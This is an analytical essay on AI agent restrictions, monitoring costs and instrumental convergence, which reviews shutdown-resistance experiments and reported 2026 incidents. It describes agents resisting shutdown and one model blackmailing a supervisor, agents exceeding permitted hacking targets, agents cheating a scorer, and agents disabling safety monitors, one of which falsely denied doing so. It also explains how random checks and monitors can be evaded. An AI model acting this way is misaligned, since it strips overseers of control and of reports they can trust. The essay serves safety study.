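It is harder to measure how much usefulness laboratories lose by restricting their own work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

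Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also halted research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each run to decide which could safely resume. In early August, it paused any internal work on Astra, a powerful model it hadn't yet released, that didn't meet its new security requirements. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no amount.

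The second pause began after the incident of 20 September and ended on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, so it lasted at most eleven days. It covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models.

METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 131 days. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for two weeks, a rival that continued at this rate would have gained roughly 8% on it in task length, or roughly 14% over the 25 days of both pauses. The real loss was presumably smaller, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research during the first pause.

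OpenAI spent the pauses strengthening its safeguards, so part of the lost usefulness was a one-time loss. It's unclear how large that part is, because the company needed a second pause within about a month of announcing the first.

Looser limits also caused problems, some of them for outsiders. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A full assessment would require comparing these organisations' losses with OpenAI's delays, but nobody has published the necessary figures.

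Physical separation would be a greater burden than the measures OpenAI chose, because research teams would have to move to the data centres. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted whether the security benefit would justify this burden for a company that took the step alone. OpenAI's offline training avoids the problem because it blocks the models' access to the web but leaves researchers' access to the data centre in place. If every laboratory had to separate its data centres, none would fall behind the others because of it, but they would all still have to move their staff.

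### The separate cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. This is overhead from oversight rather than restriction, because the agent can do all its usual work until the monitor triggers a stop.

The 20% applies only to the activity OpenAI monitors, and the company hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing that is. If it monitored a quarter of the computing it uses to run models, the total used to run them would rise by 5%. The Next Web reports that the expense comes from internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

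Monitoring and restriction can partly replace each other. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely may feel able to leave more connections open, and one that confines them securely may need to monitor less of what they do.

### When a firm limit makes an agent more useful

The clearest benefit of a firm boundary is fewer interruptions. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that limits which files and servers the agent can reach and lets it work freely within those limits. In the company's internal use, permission requests fell by 84%. If each request took ten seconds to approve, a session with 100 requests would go from about 17 minutes of approvals to less than three. Anthropic doesn't say how many people it counted or whether they did the same kind of work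 with and without the sandbox.

The requests don't seem to have been an effective protection. If they had been, the time saved would not have justified losing it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests, and later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment.

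Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own files than with a test project, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automated check that it sells as part of its product. Even if real users refused three times as often, though, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. A sandbox that cuts the number of requests from 100 to 16 could keep users in the early phase, when they are more attentive, but most of the protection would still have to come from the sandbox itself.

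This comparison is with an agent that asks for approval at every step. Davidovich and colleagues instead compared agents with and without rules when nobody approved anything in either case. With the rules, all twelve agents were less successful and more expensive. A firm boundary therefore tends to make an agent more useful than constant approval does, but less useful than having neither. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without any approval requests have no interruptions for a sandbox to remove, so for those users it would only reduce usefulness until it prevented an accident.

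People may also give a restricted agent more work. Anthropic says a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change the data. To complete as many tasks as before, the number attempted has to be multiplied by the old success rate divided by the new one. Under the strictest rules, Grok 4.5 would need 9% more tasks and Luna 33% more. In Lim's simulation, the increase would be 41%. More attempts also mean more failures for somebody to clean up.

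Anthropic gives no figure for how much more work its customers delegate because of a sandbox. Its closest figure is that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway. The check also evaluates each action individually instead of blocking a whole area, so the figure can't establish the value of a restriction.

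A company may also loosen the limits as its trust in an AI grows. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, access that it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

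## Do restrictions leave the incentive to seek control in place?

A restriction leaves an agent's goals unchanged, so an agent that has lost a good option could usually achieve its goals better if it got the option back. Critics conclude that restrictions treat only a symptom, and they are right that the incentive to seek control remains. But an agent can act on that incentive only if some action still open to it could lift the restriction, and trying is worthwhile only if the likely gain outweighs the risk.

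### The coffee robot

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. The invoice agent's final goal is to close invoices, and getting the bank password is an instrumental goal. The criticism of restrictions depends on the claim that a few instrumental goals, including removing limits, help with almost any final goal.

The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026). A robot has the objective of fetching coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, even if nobody programmed it to value its own existence. Russell expected the same of a machine designed to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi, and of a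 machine with "more or less any definite objective".

Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument about a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his warning that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012, Bostrom stated the general thesis, now known as *instrumental convergence*, that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list included self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources.

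Connection limits, time limits and off-switches all make it harder for an AI to gain control, so an AI with almost any goal seems to have a reason to remove them. If people block one way of removing them, the AI has the same reason to look for another.

An agent can learn to avoid dying even when its goal has little to do with survival. Conitzer cites a study of game-playing agents that learned by curiosity. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but they avoided it because the start had become too familiar.

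### What lifting a limit is worth to the agent

With A for the full action space, A′ for what the restriction leaves, and V(a) for the value of an action by the agent's own goals, the agent's gain from lifting the limit is

max V(a) over A − max V(a) over A′.

The inequality in the first section means this gain is never negative. If people tighten the limit, the set shrinks, so the second term falls or stays the same and the gain grows or stays the same.

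The invented numbers in the first section's invoice example show how this affects behaviour. Without any limit, the agent would pay every invoice and score 10. Suppose it can try to talk the clerk into lifting whatever limit is in force. It scores 10 if it succeeds, but if it fails, the company suspends it and it scores 0. If the probability of success is p, the agent's expected score from trying is 10p, so it does better by trying only if 10p is more than it can score within the limit.

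| Limit | Best score within the limit | Gain from lifting it | Trying pays if it succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment without a matching order | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| No bank connection | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Reading and sorting only | 1 | 9 | 10% |

If the clerk gives in one time in five, the agent does its ordinary work under the first two limits but tries to get past the third. A company that tightens a limit without making the clerk harder to persuade may therefore cause the attempt it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith similarly observes that, for agents with differing values, the incentive to turn to conflict is often strongest when their cooperative options are worst.

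Even an agent with exactly the company's values would gain 3 by getting the bank connection back, so a gain from lifting a limit isn't a sign of misalignment.

With an off-switch, the gain from disabling it depends on how likely people are to use it before the agent finishes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody switches the agent off. For a one-day job, disabling the switch raises the chance of finishing from 99% to 100%. A coffee robot with a 2% chance of spilling the coffee while it tampers with its switch does better to leave the switch alone. For a job that takes a year, the agent's chance of finishing with the switch intact is

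0.99^365 ≈ 2.6%,

so disabling it is worth nearly as much as the whole job. Both agents have a reason to disable the switch, but only the second has a strong one.

### What an agent can influence

An agent may benefit from a change that it has no way to bring about. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to distinguish between benefiting from a change and being able to cause it. These diagrams show the agent's decision, its score, and the variables that connect them, with arrows from causes to effects.

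In one of their examples, a system chooses posts to show a user and is scored by the number of clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's later opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks, because opinions affect what people click on. The user's original opinions also influence the later ones, but no arrow runs from the posts to the original opinions, since the system can't change the past.

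A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could score higher by setting it freely. Users' original opinions and their later opinions can both have this. An *instrumental control incentive* exists only if the agent's own decision can affect its score through the variable. This is possible for the later opinions but not the original ones, so the system may show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

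In symbols, with V for the agent's score, X for the variable and o for what the agent observes before deciding, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

𝔼(V_{X_d} | o) ≠ 𝔼(V | o).

Here d is a possible decision, and V_{X_d} is the score the agent would get if X took the value that d would give it while everything else went as it does under the agent's policy. If changing X alone in this way changes the expected score, the agent can use X as a tool. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the diagram has a path from the decision through X to the score.

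*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a chess program to explain why the narrower concept is needed. The program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. A list of everything an agent would benefit from controlling therefore overstates the incentives that shape its behaviour.

The same distinction applies to restrictions. If the clerk can restore the invoice agent's bank connection, a path runs from the agent's messages through the clerk's decision to the payments, and the agent may have an instrumental control incentive to persuade the clerk. If only a bank employee can restore the connection, and the agent cannot affect that employee, there is no path and so no instrumental control incentive, even though restoring the connection would still be worth 6 to the agent.

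A restriction that cuts every path from an AI's actions to a variable removes the incentive to control that variable in a narrow sense, but the value of control stays the same because the variable still affects the AI's score. The alternative is to stop the variable from affecting the score. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. This changes the system's objective, as do the proposals to remove an agent's incentive to resist control.

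These diagrams show where an incentive can arise but not how strong it is. Their accuracy also depends on what the people who draw them know, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive.

### Limits that must hold against a more capable agent

In these terms, the superhuman strategies that worry Carlsmith are paths that people failed to draw. The company may have thought of the clerk and the bank employee, but not of some third way to restore the connection. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction about a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out."

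People can also check an agent's actions as it works, since recognising a harmful plan is easier than anticipating every possible one. But they may not have time to check everything. If they check a random 10% of actions, a plan with three harmful steps has a

0.9³ ≈ 73%

chance of escaping every check, while one with 30 harmful steps has a chance of about 4%. Random checks therefore offer little protection against short plans. Carlsmith adds that checks may be too slow if the agent concentrates its harmful actions in a short period, even when people check all of them.

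A capable agent may also do badly on purpose on tests of its abilities, so that people design limits for a weaker system than the one they have. Using other AIs to check the agent helps only if they don't cooperate with it. Developers can't solve the problem by keeping a superintelligence bad at hacking or persuasion, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything.

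Carlsmith therefore expects that confining a superintelligence would take superhuman help. If the helper is another AI, its developers have to trust its motives, which they hoped the restriction would let them avoid. This is the most serious part of the criticism, but it concerns systems much more capable than their guards, so it doesn't follow that a bank rule fails against an agent with no way around it.

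### Does almost any goal create the incentive?

The coffee robot is only one example, and several authors have tried to prove a more general result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected score, but whose goals are unknown. It can move to one of two positions, and the first offers every prospect the second does, plus some others. The first position is therefore at least as good for any goals and strictly better for some, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it.

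Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one prospect, the future in which it does nothing. An agent that survives could get roughly the same future by doing nothing, and it also has other options. The theorem applies in the same way to lifting a limit without giving anything up, because the unrestricted agent has every option the restricted agent has.

In practice, lifting a limit usually means giving something up, and most choices open some options while closing others. Tarsney proves that in such cases we can't say in general which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions that give an agent different kinds of power. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.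 An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, because in the second it would avoid it only 11 times out of 12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where it gets that outcome one time in four rather than one time in nine.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour best when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. The idea may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky.

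Another argument, a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), is based on counting goals. In a simplified case, an agent must end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter, so in the other three quarters the agent does best by staying on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If 97 of 100 possible end states are in Dreamland, the highest reward is there in 97% of the possible arrangements of rewards. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then enter Dreamland, which would make the danger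 easy to avoid. If one replies that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't affect Russell's coffee robot argument, which starts with one goal and points out that shutdown would prevent the robot from achieving it. Clark defends the general argument in the same way, arguing that if a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely, however many other goals the agent might have had.

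Conitzer accepts the self-preservation argument for most goals and builds on an exception that Russell's "more or less" leaves open. An AI whose main goal is its own shutdown has no reason to protect itself, and Conitzer proposes using such a goal as a safety device. The paper also extends part of the argument to this kind of AI, which may gather power while it is unable to shut down, possibly to reach the switch.

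### From having a reason to acting on it

Thorstad's more important objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might likewise forgo power because of what it would have to do to get it. Thorstad adds that an agent may want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity, and arguments that AI threatens catastrophe depend on it wanting that much.

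He is right about catastrophe, but the criticism of restrictions does not depend on one. An invoice agent that persuades the clerk to hand over the bank password has defeated the restriction without seeking power over humanity. It only has to value fewer interruptions or more closed invoices slightly more than respecting the limit.

To show that language models weigh competing aims, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent does during a long task, when getting past a limit may look like a small technical step.

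Clark argues that even real concern for human welfare may not be enough. An AI with that goal has good reason not to harm people, but it can weaken their control without harming most of them. Suppose an AI adds up the welfare of a million people and five members of staff can switch it off. If it manipulates those five, and the harm goes no further than them, the loss counts for at most

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005%

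of the total, assuming that everyone starts out equally well off. If the AI expects to raise the total by more than that once nobody can interrupt it, its goal favours the manipulation.

The calculation assumes that the AI is sure of its goal and sees no benefit in having people correct its mistakes. Clark concedes that the second assumption matters most. An AI that expects to make errors has a reason to preserve the five staff members' ability to stop it, however small a share of the population they are.

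The criticism also assumes that the agent pursues its goals consistently and plans far enough ahead. A myopic agent gains little from disabling an off-switch that people probably won't use before the episode ends. An agent whose choices don't follow a consistent ranking of outcomes may not have a well-defined V. Clark notes that some designs for removing the incentive deliberately give the agent an incomplete ranking, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

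Clark also accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent may have a reason to remove a limit and still leave it alone, because the gain is small or something else matters more to it. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI systems act on such reasons.

### What people gain while a limit holds

An agent's reason to lift its limit does no harm if the agent has no way to lift it. Clark calls the value of weaker oversight an incentive where the agent has a worthwhile way to weaken it, and "a regret where none is available".

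This answers the criticism only while the agent has no way to change its limits. Most useful agents exchange messages with people, some of whom can change those limits or know somebody who can. A new way can also appear by accident, for example when the company gives the clerk authority over the bank connection. The agent then has an incentive to change limits it could previously only regret, even though its goals are the same.

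A limit that will eventually fail can still give people time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests doing safety research with AIs that are still too weak to overcome their confinement, so that people can learn how to shape the motives of more powerful systems. He thinks developers may be able to rely heavily on restrictions at this stage, but only temporarily.

A restricted agent's behaviour also provides evidence, but good behaviour is easy to misread. If a weak agent tries to get past a limit and fails, its developers learn about a problem before it can do much harm. If it doesn't try, they learn much less. In the table above, an agent without a bank connection doesn't try to persuade the clerk if it would succeed 20% of the time. If it becomes persuasive enough to succeed 50% of the time, the same goals give it a reason to try, so its earlier good behaviour showed only that the attempt wasn't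 yet worthwhile.

This is also a problem for the plan to watch an AI until it becomes dangerously capable and then switch it off. Conitzer points out that by the time people recognise the danger, the AI may already be able to prevent the shutdown.

Blocking a harmful payment is worth doing even if the agent would still like to make it, just as insulin is worth taking because it keeps people with diabetes alive, even though it doesn't cure them. Unlike diabetes, however, a capable agent might look for ways around its limits.

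### Which version of the criticism survives

These replies show that restrictions can be useful even if an AI keeps its reason to seek control. The AI may be unable to act on that reason, and many agents have goals too weak or too short-sighted to make an attempt worthwhile.

A restriction gives no protection once the agent can get past it, and it doesn't make the agent less likely to do so. If an agent consistently pursues long-term goals, a tighter limit can give it more reason to try, and greater ability can make the attempt more likely to succeed. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if both have the same goals and neither has misbehaved.

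An agent has less to gain from removing a narrow limit that blocks only the harmful action than from removing a broad one. But broad limits block more unforeseen dangers, so developers who need one should take particular care over who can lift it and whether the agent can influence that person. In the invoice example, moving control of the bank connection from the clerk to someone the agent can't reach would do more good than cutting the agent's permissions again.

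## Do current AI systems respect limits and orders to stop?

Current AI systems usually stop when clearly told to, but some carry on, and in 2026 several agents got past limits during assigned work. Most of the evidence suggests that these systems were trying to finish a task or raise a score, and that ambiguous instructions sometimes contributed. There is little evidence so far that they act to keep running for its own sake.

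An order to stop that reaches an agent as a message is an instruction, not an off-switch, because the agent can still carry on. Tests with such orders therefore show how agents behave when they have that option, as the coffee robot does.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American research group, published the first results of a test in which an agent solves a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the agent learns that its next request will shut down the machine. It can make the request and allow the shutdown, or interfere and keep solving problems.

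According to the news site DIGIT, three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and Codex-mini, each prevented the shutdown at least once, although Palisade had told them to allow it. Codex-mini did so most often, in 12 of 100 runs. Palisade suspected that the cause was the models' trial-and-error training on maths and coding problems, which may reward getting around obstacles more than following instructions.

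A later Palisade study covered thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction to allow it lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction specified that it applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

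The high rates without an instruction aren't very surprising because, as Thorstad points out, the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that this was a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about his subject, catastrophes. But a company that wants its agent to stop would be unhappy with 72% even when little is at stake.

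### Were the instructions unclear?

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, offered a simpler explanation: the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which mattered more. The researchers rebuilt the test so that the agent had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway made it fail. They then varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

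| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

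The 7% figure looks worse than it is because the researchers counted any response other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. Even trying to hand in the answers early counted as one, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. BlueDot, a training organisation, published a one-week replication with o4-mini that found the same effect of clearer wording. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

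Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. In runs where it did not comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning cited a need to complete the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Some of the resistance may therefore have occurred because the model was treating the situation as a puzzle to solve.

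Palisade responds that the two teams largely agree. It says it never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains most of the resistance. Some of the press reported otherwise, including TRT World, whose *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) attributed the idea of a "survival drive" to Palisade's research.

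Palisade disputes that clear wording solves the problem. In its follow-up tests, which Futurism quotes, removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" the resistance. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test, it also worked less well than their own. Palisade adds that one can nearly always find wording that removes a particular behaviour, so finding it doesn't explain why the behaviour appeared. Palisade says it found the resistance in about the second set-up it tried, which counts against the suspicion that it kept trying set-ups until one produced resistance.

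A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested instead that the model may see that avoiding shutdown would help it, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, developers would have to write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, including those they hadn't thought of. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a model that protects its current task and has no general tendency to protect itself. That is probably right, but the coffee robot would resist shutdown even without such a tendency.

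### Newer models and orders they can verify

An agent may also ignore an order because it doubts where the order came from. Text that tells an agent to stop could come from its operator or from a stranger who planted it in a file. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for checking the sender. They inserted one of six stop orders into recordings of agents working on programming and other computing tasks, then observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 such tests across seven models.

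The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The table covers the set with the highest rate. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised order to stop in the data the agent was reading, and the agent should have kept working.

| Model | Ignored an order it could verify | Ignored an order it couldn't verify | Stopped for a planted order |
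|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models couldn't check who had sent an order to stop, Gemini stopped for almost anyone, and Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders. Fable 5 ignored no genuine orders once it could verify them, so it seems to have ignored the earlier ones because it doubted the sender. A developer who tested only whether the models obeyed genuine orders might have preferred Gemini, even though an attacker could halt it with a line of text in a spreadsheet.

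Doubt about whether an order is genuine doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the agent had checked the order and learned that it was genuine. Some of these were probably slips, since in 18.5% of failures in those sessions the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Other agents put the task first. After being warned that the computing budget was almost used up and ordered to stop immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

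On the two standard sets of tasks, most agents that disobeyed simply issued their next command without saying they refused. A monitor that looks for refusals would therefore miss most of the disobedience on these tasks. It would work better to check whether the agent is still acting.

### ControlBench

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) found a much higher failure rate using ControlBench, a test they built and described in *Position*. Each of its 900 tasks gives an agent a risky job, such as gathering information about a company's internal systems, together with a restriction or a signal to stop. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Adding safety skills lowered this to 58%, and a system that selected skills automatically lowered it to 59%.

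The 63% score counts other failures as well as ignored orders to stop, such as giving useful advice on a forbidden goal or attempting a forbidden action. The tasks were also developed with techniques for tricking models into misbehaving. Li and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and then pursued the same goal by another route. In effect, the agents treated the restriction as a mere preference. Safety skills that only advise the agent have the same weakness.

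### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

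The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the cheating.

This conclusion about motive rests partly on transcripts of what the agents wrote, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze. OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, though METR says none of the redactions was important to its conclusions, apart from those it points out.

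The second case is a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents went beyond their written list of permitted targets. Between 25 and 28 July, they took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

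Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the models took these actions while trying to complete their evaluations. AISI isn't sure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it took them for characters in a simulation, it misjudged its situation but still ignored the list of targets. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so separate runs can build on each other even if no agent intends it.

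On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to post messages in the workplace chat and took this as a reason to suppress security alerts. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying existing code, then told its user that it had not removed it.

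Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that the first agent had initially decided, correctly, that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts, but the first agent then reversed its decision. In the other case, another agent had already told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor.

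*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't established whether its agents disabled the monitors because they were overzealous in following instructions or because they tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). To find out, it plans paired tests, repeated runs from the same starting point and measurements inside the models. If agents dropped a monitor more often than some other component in otherwise identical tasks, that would suggest a tendency to evade monitoring specifically.

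### Finishing the task, staying on, or misreading the order

An agent might carry on past a limit or an order to stop because it is trying to finish its task, is trying to keep itself running, or has misread its instructions. Each of these causes, acting alone, should lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | Drive to finish the task | Wish to keep running | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
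| The order comes after the task is done | Stops | Resists | Stops |
| The order comes mid-task and clearly has priority | Resists | Resists | Stops |
| The agent also learns that a newer model will replace it | No change | Resists more | No change |

A wish to keep running is the least supported explanation for why models resist shutdown. In the DeepMind tests, all three models stopped once their task was done, and the threat of replacement made no difference. The best evidence for such a wish is a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad describes. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The DeepMind results don't refute this, because the models in those tests were clearly instructed to accept being replaced. But few real jobs would present a model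 with both a threat and the means to resist it, as the emails did.

Misreading explains much of the failure to obey orders to stop. Clearer wording raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%, and being able to verify orders had a similar effect on Fable 5. But misreading doesn't explain why Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs after being told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished, or why some newer models kept working after verifying an order to stop.

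Misread instructions only partly explain the October incidents. A merely confused agent should err in both directions, sometimes keeping a safeguard it was free to remove. Both of OpenAI's agents made errors that removed an obstacle. Two cases are very few, though, and nobody would have published a report about an agent that was too careful with a monitor. The Astra agent's false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstood instruction.

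A drive to finish the task is the explanation that fits the widest range of evidence, including OpenAI's long-running model, which kept trying to get past barriers where earlier models had stopped. This explanation also predicts that agents will resist more as they near the end of the task. On one of the two standard sets of tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% at the end. On the other, they peaked in the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen treated the orders as suspicious less often.

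In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents seem to have pursued a high score rather than just trying to finish the task, since nobody had asked them to fool the scorer. Training rewards high scores, and this behavior agrees with Palisade's original suspicion. Such training may also affect how an agent reads an unclear instruction. If only one reading lets it finish, it may settle on that one, as the Sol agent did after reconsidering. Misreading and the drive to finish would then both contribute to failures, and clearer instructions would prevent some of them without removing the drive.

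The evidence therefore supports a weak form of the theoretical prediction. Agents sometimes resist a limit because it stands in the way of another goal, but a clear instruction is usually enough to stop them. The three incidents are not good evidence about whether agents obey an order to stop, because they mainly concern limits that agents passed before anyone tried to stop them. The slow response to the run of 20 September is not good evidence either, because the delay was OpenAI's, not the agent's.

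### How much carries over to ordinary products

AISI had switched off the filters that normally prevent models from helping with hacking, and had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI made this judgement about its own products after the event, but it is plausible because customers' agents work under more safeguards than agents in a hacking test.

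The shutdown tests are tame, and models may recognise them as tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the standard tasks but 0.79 for the developers' sessions, about the same as for transcripts of real use. The developers' sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary coding work, and in them four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, stopped every time.

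The October incidents are also better evidence about normal use than the break-ins are. They happened during routine programming with models that the public could already use, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes, and no outside website or service was hacked. Few customers would have noticed that a monitor was missing, particularly if the agent told them it was still there.

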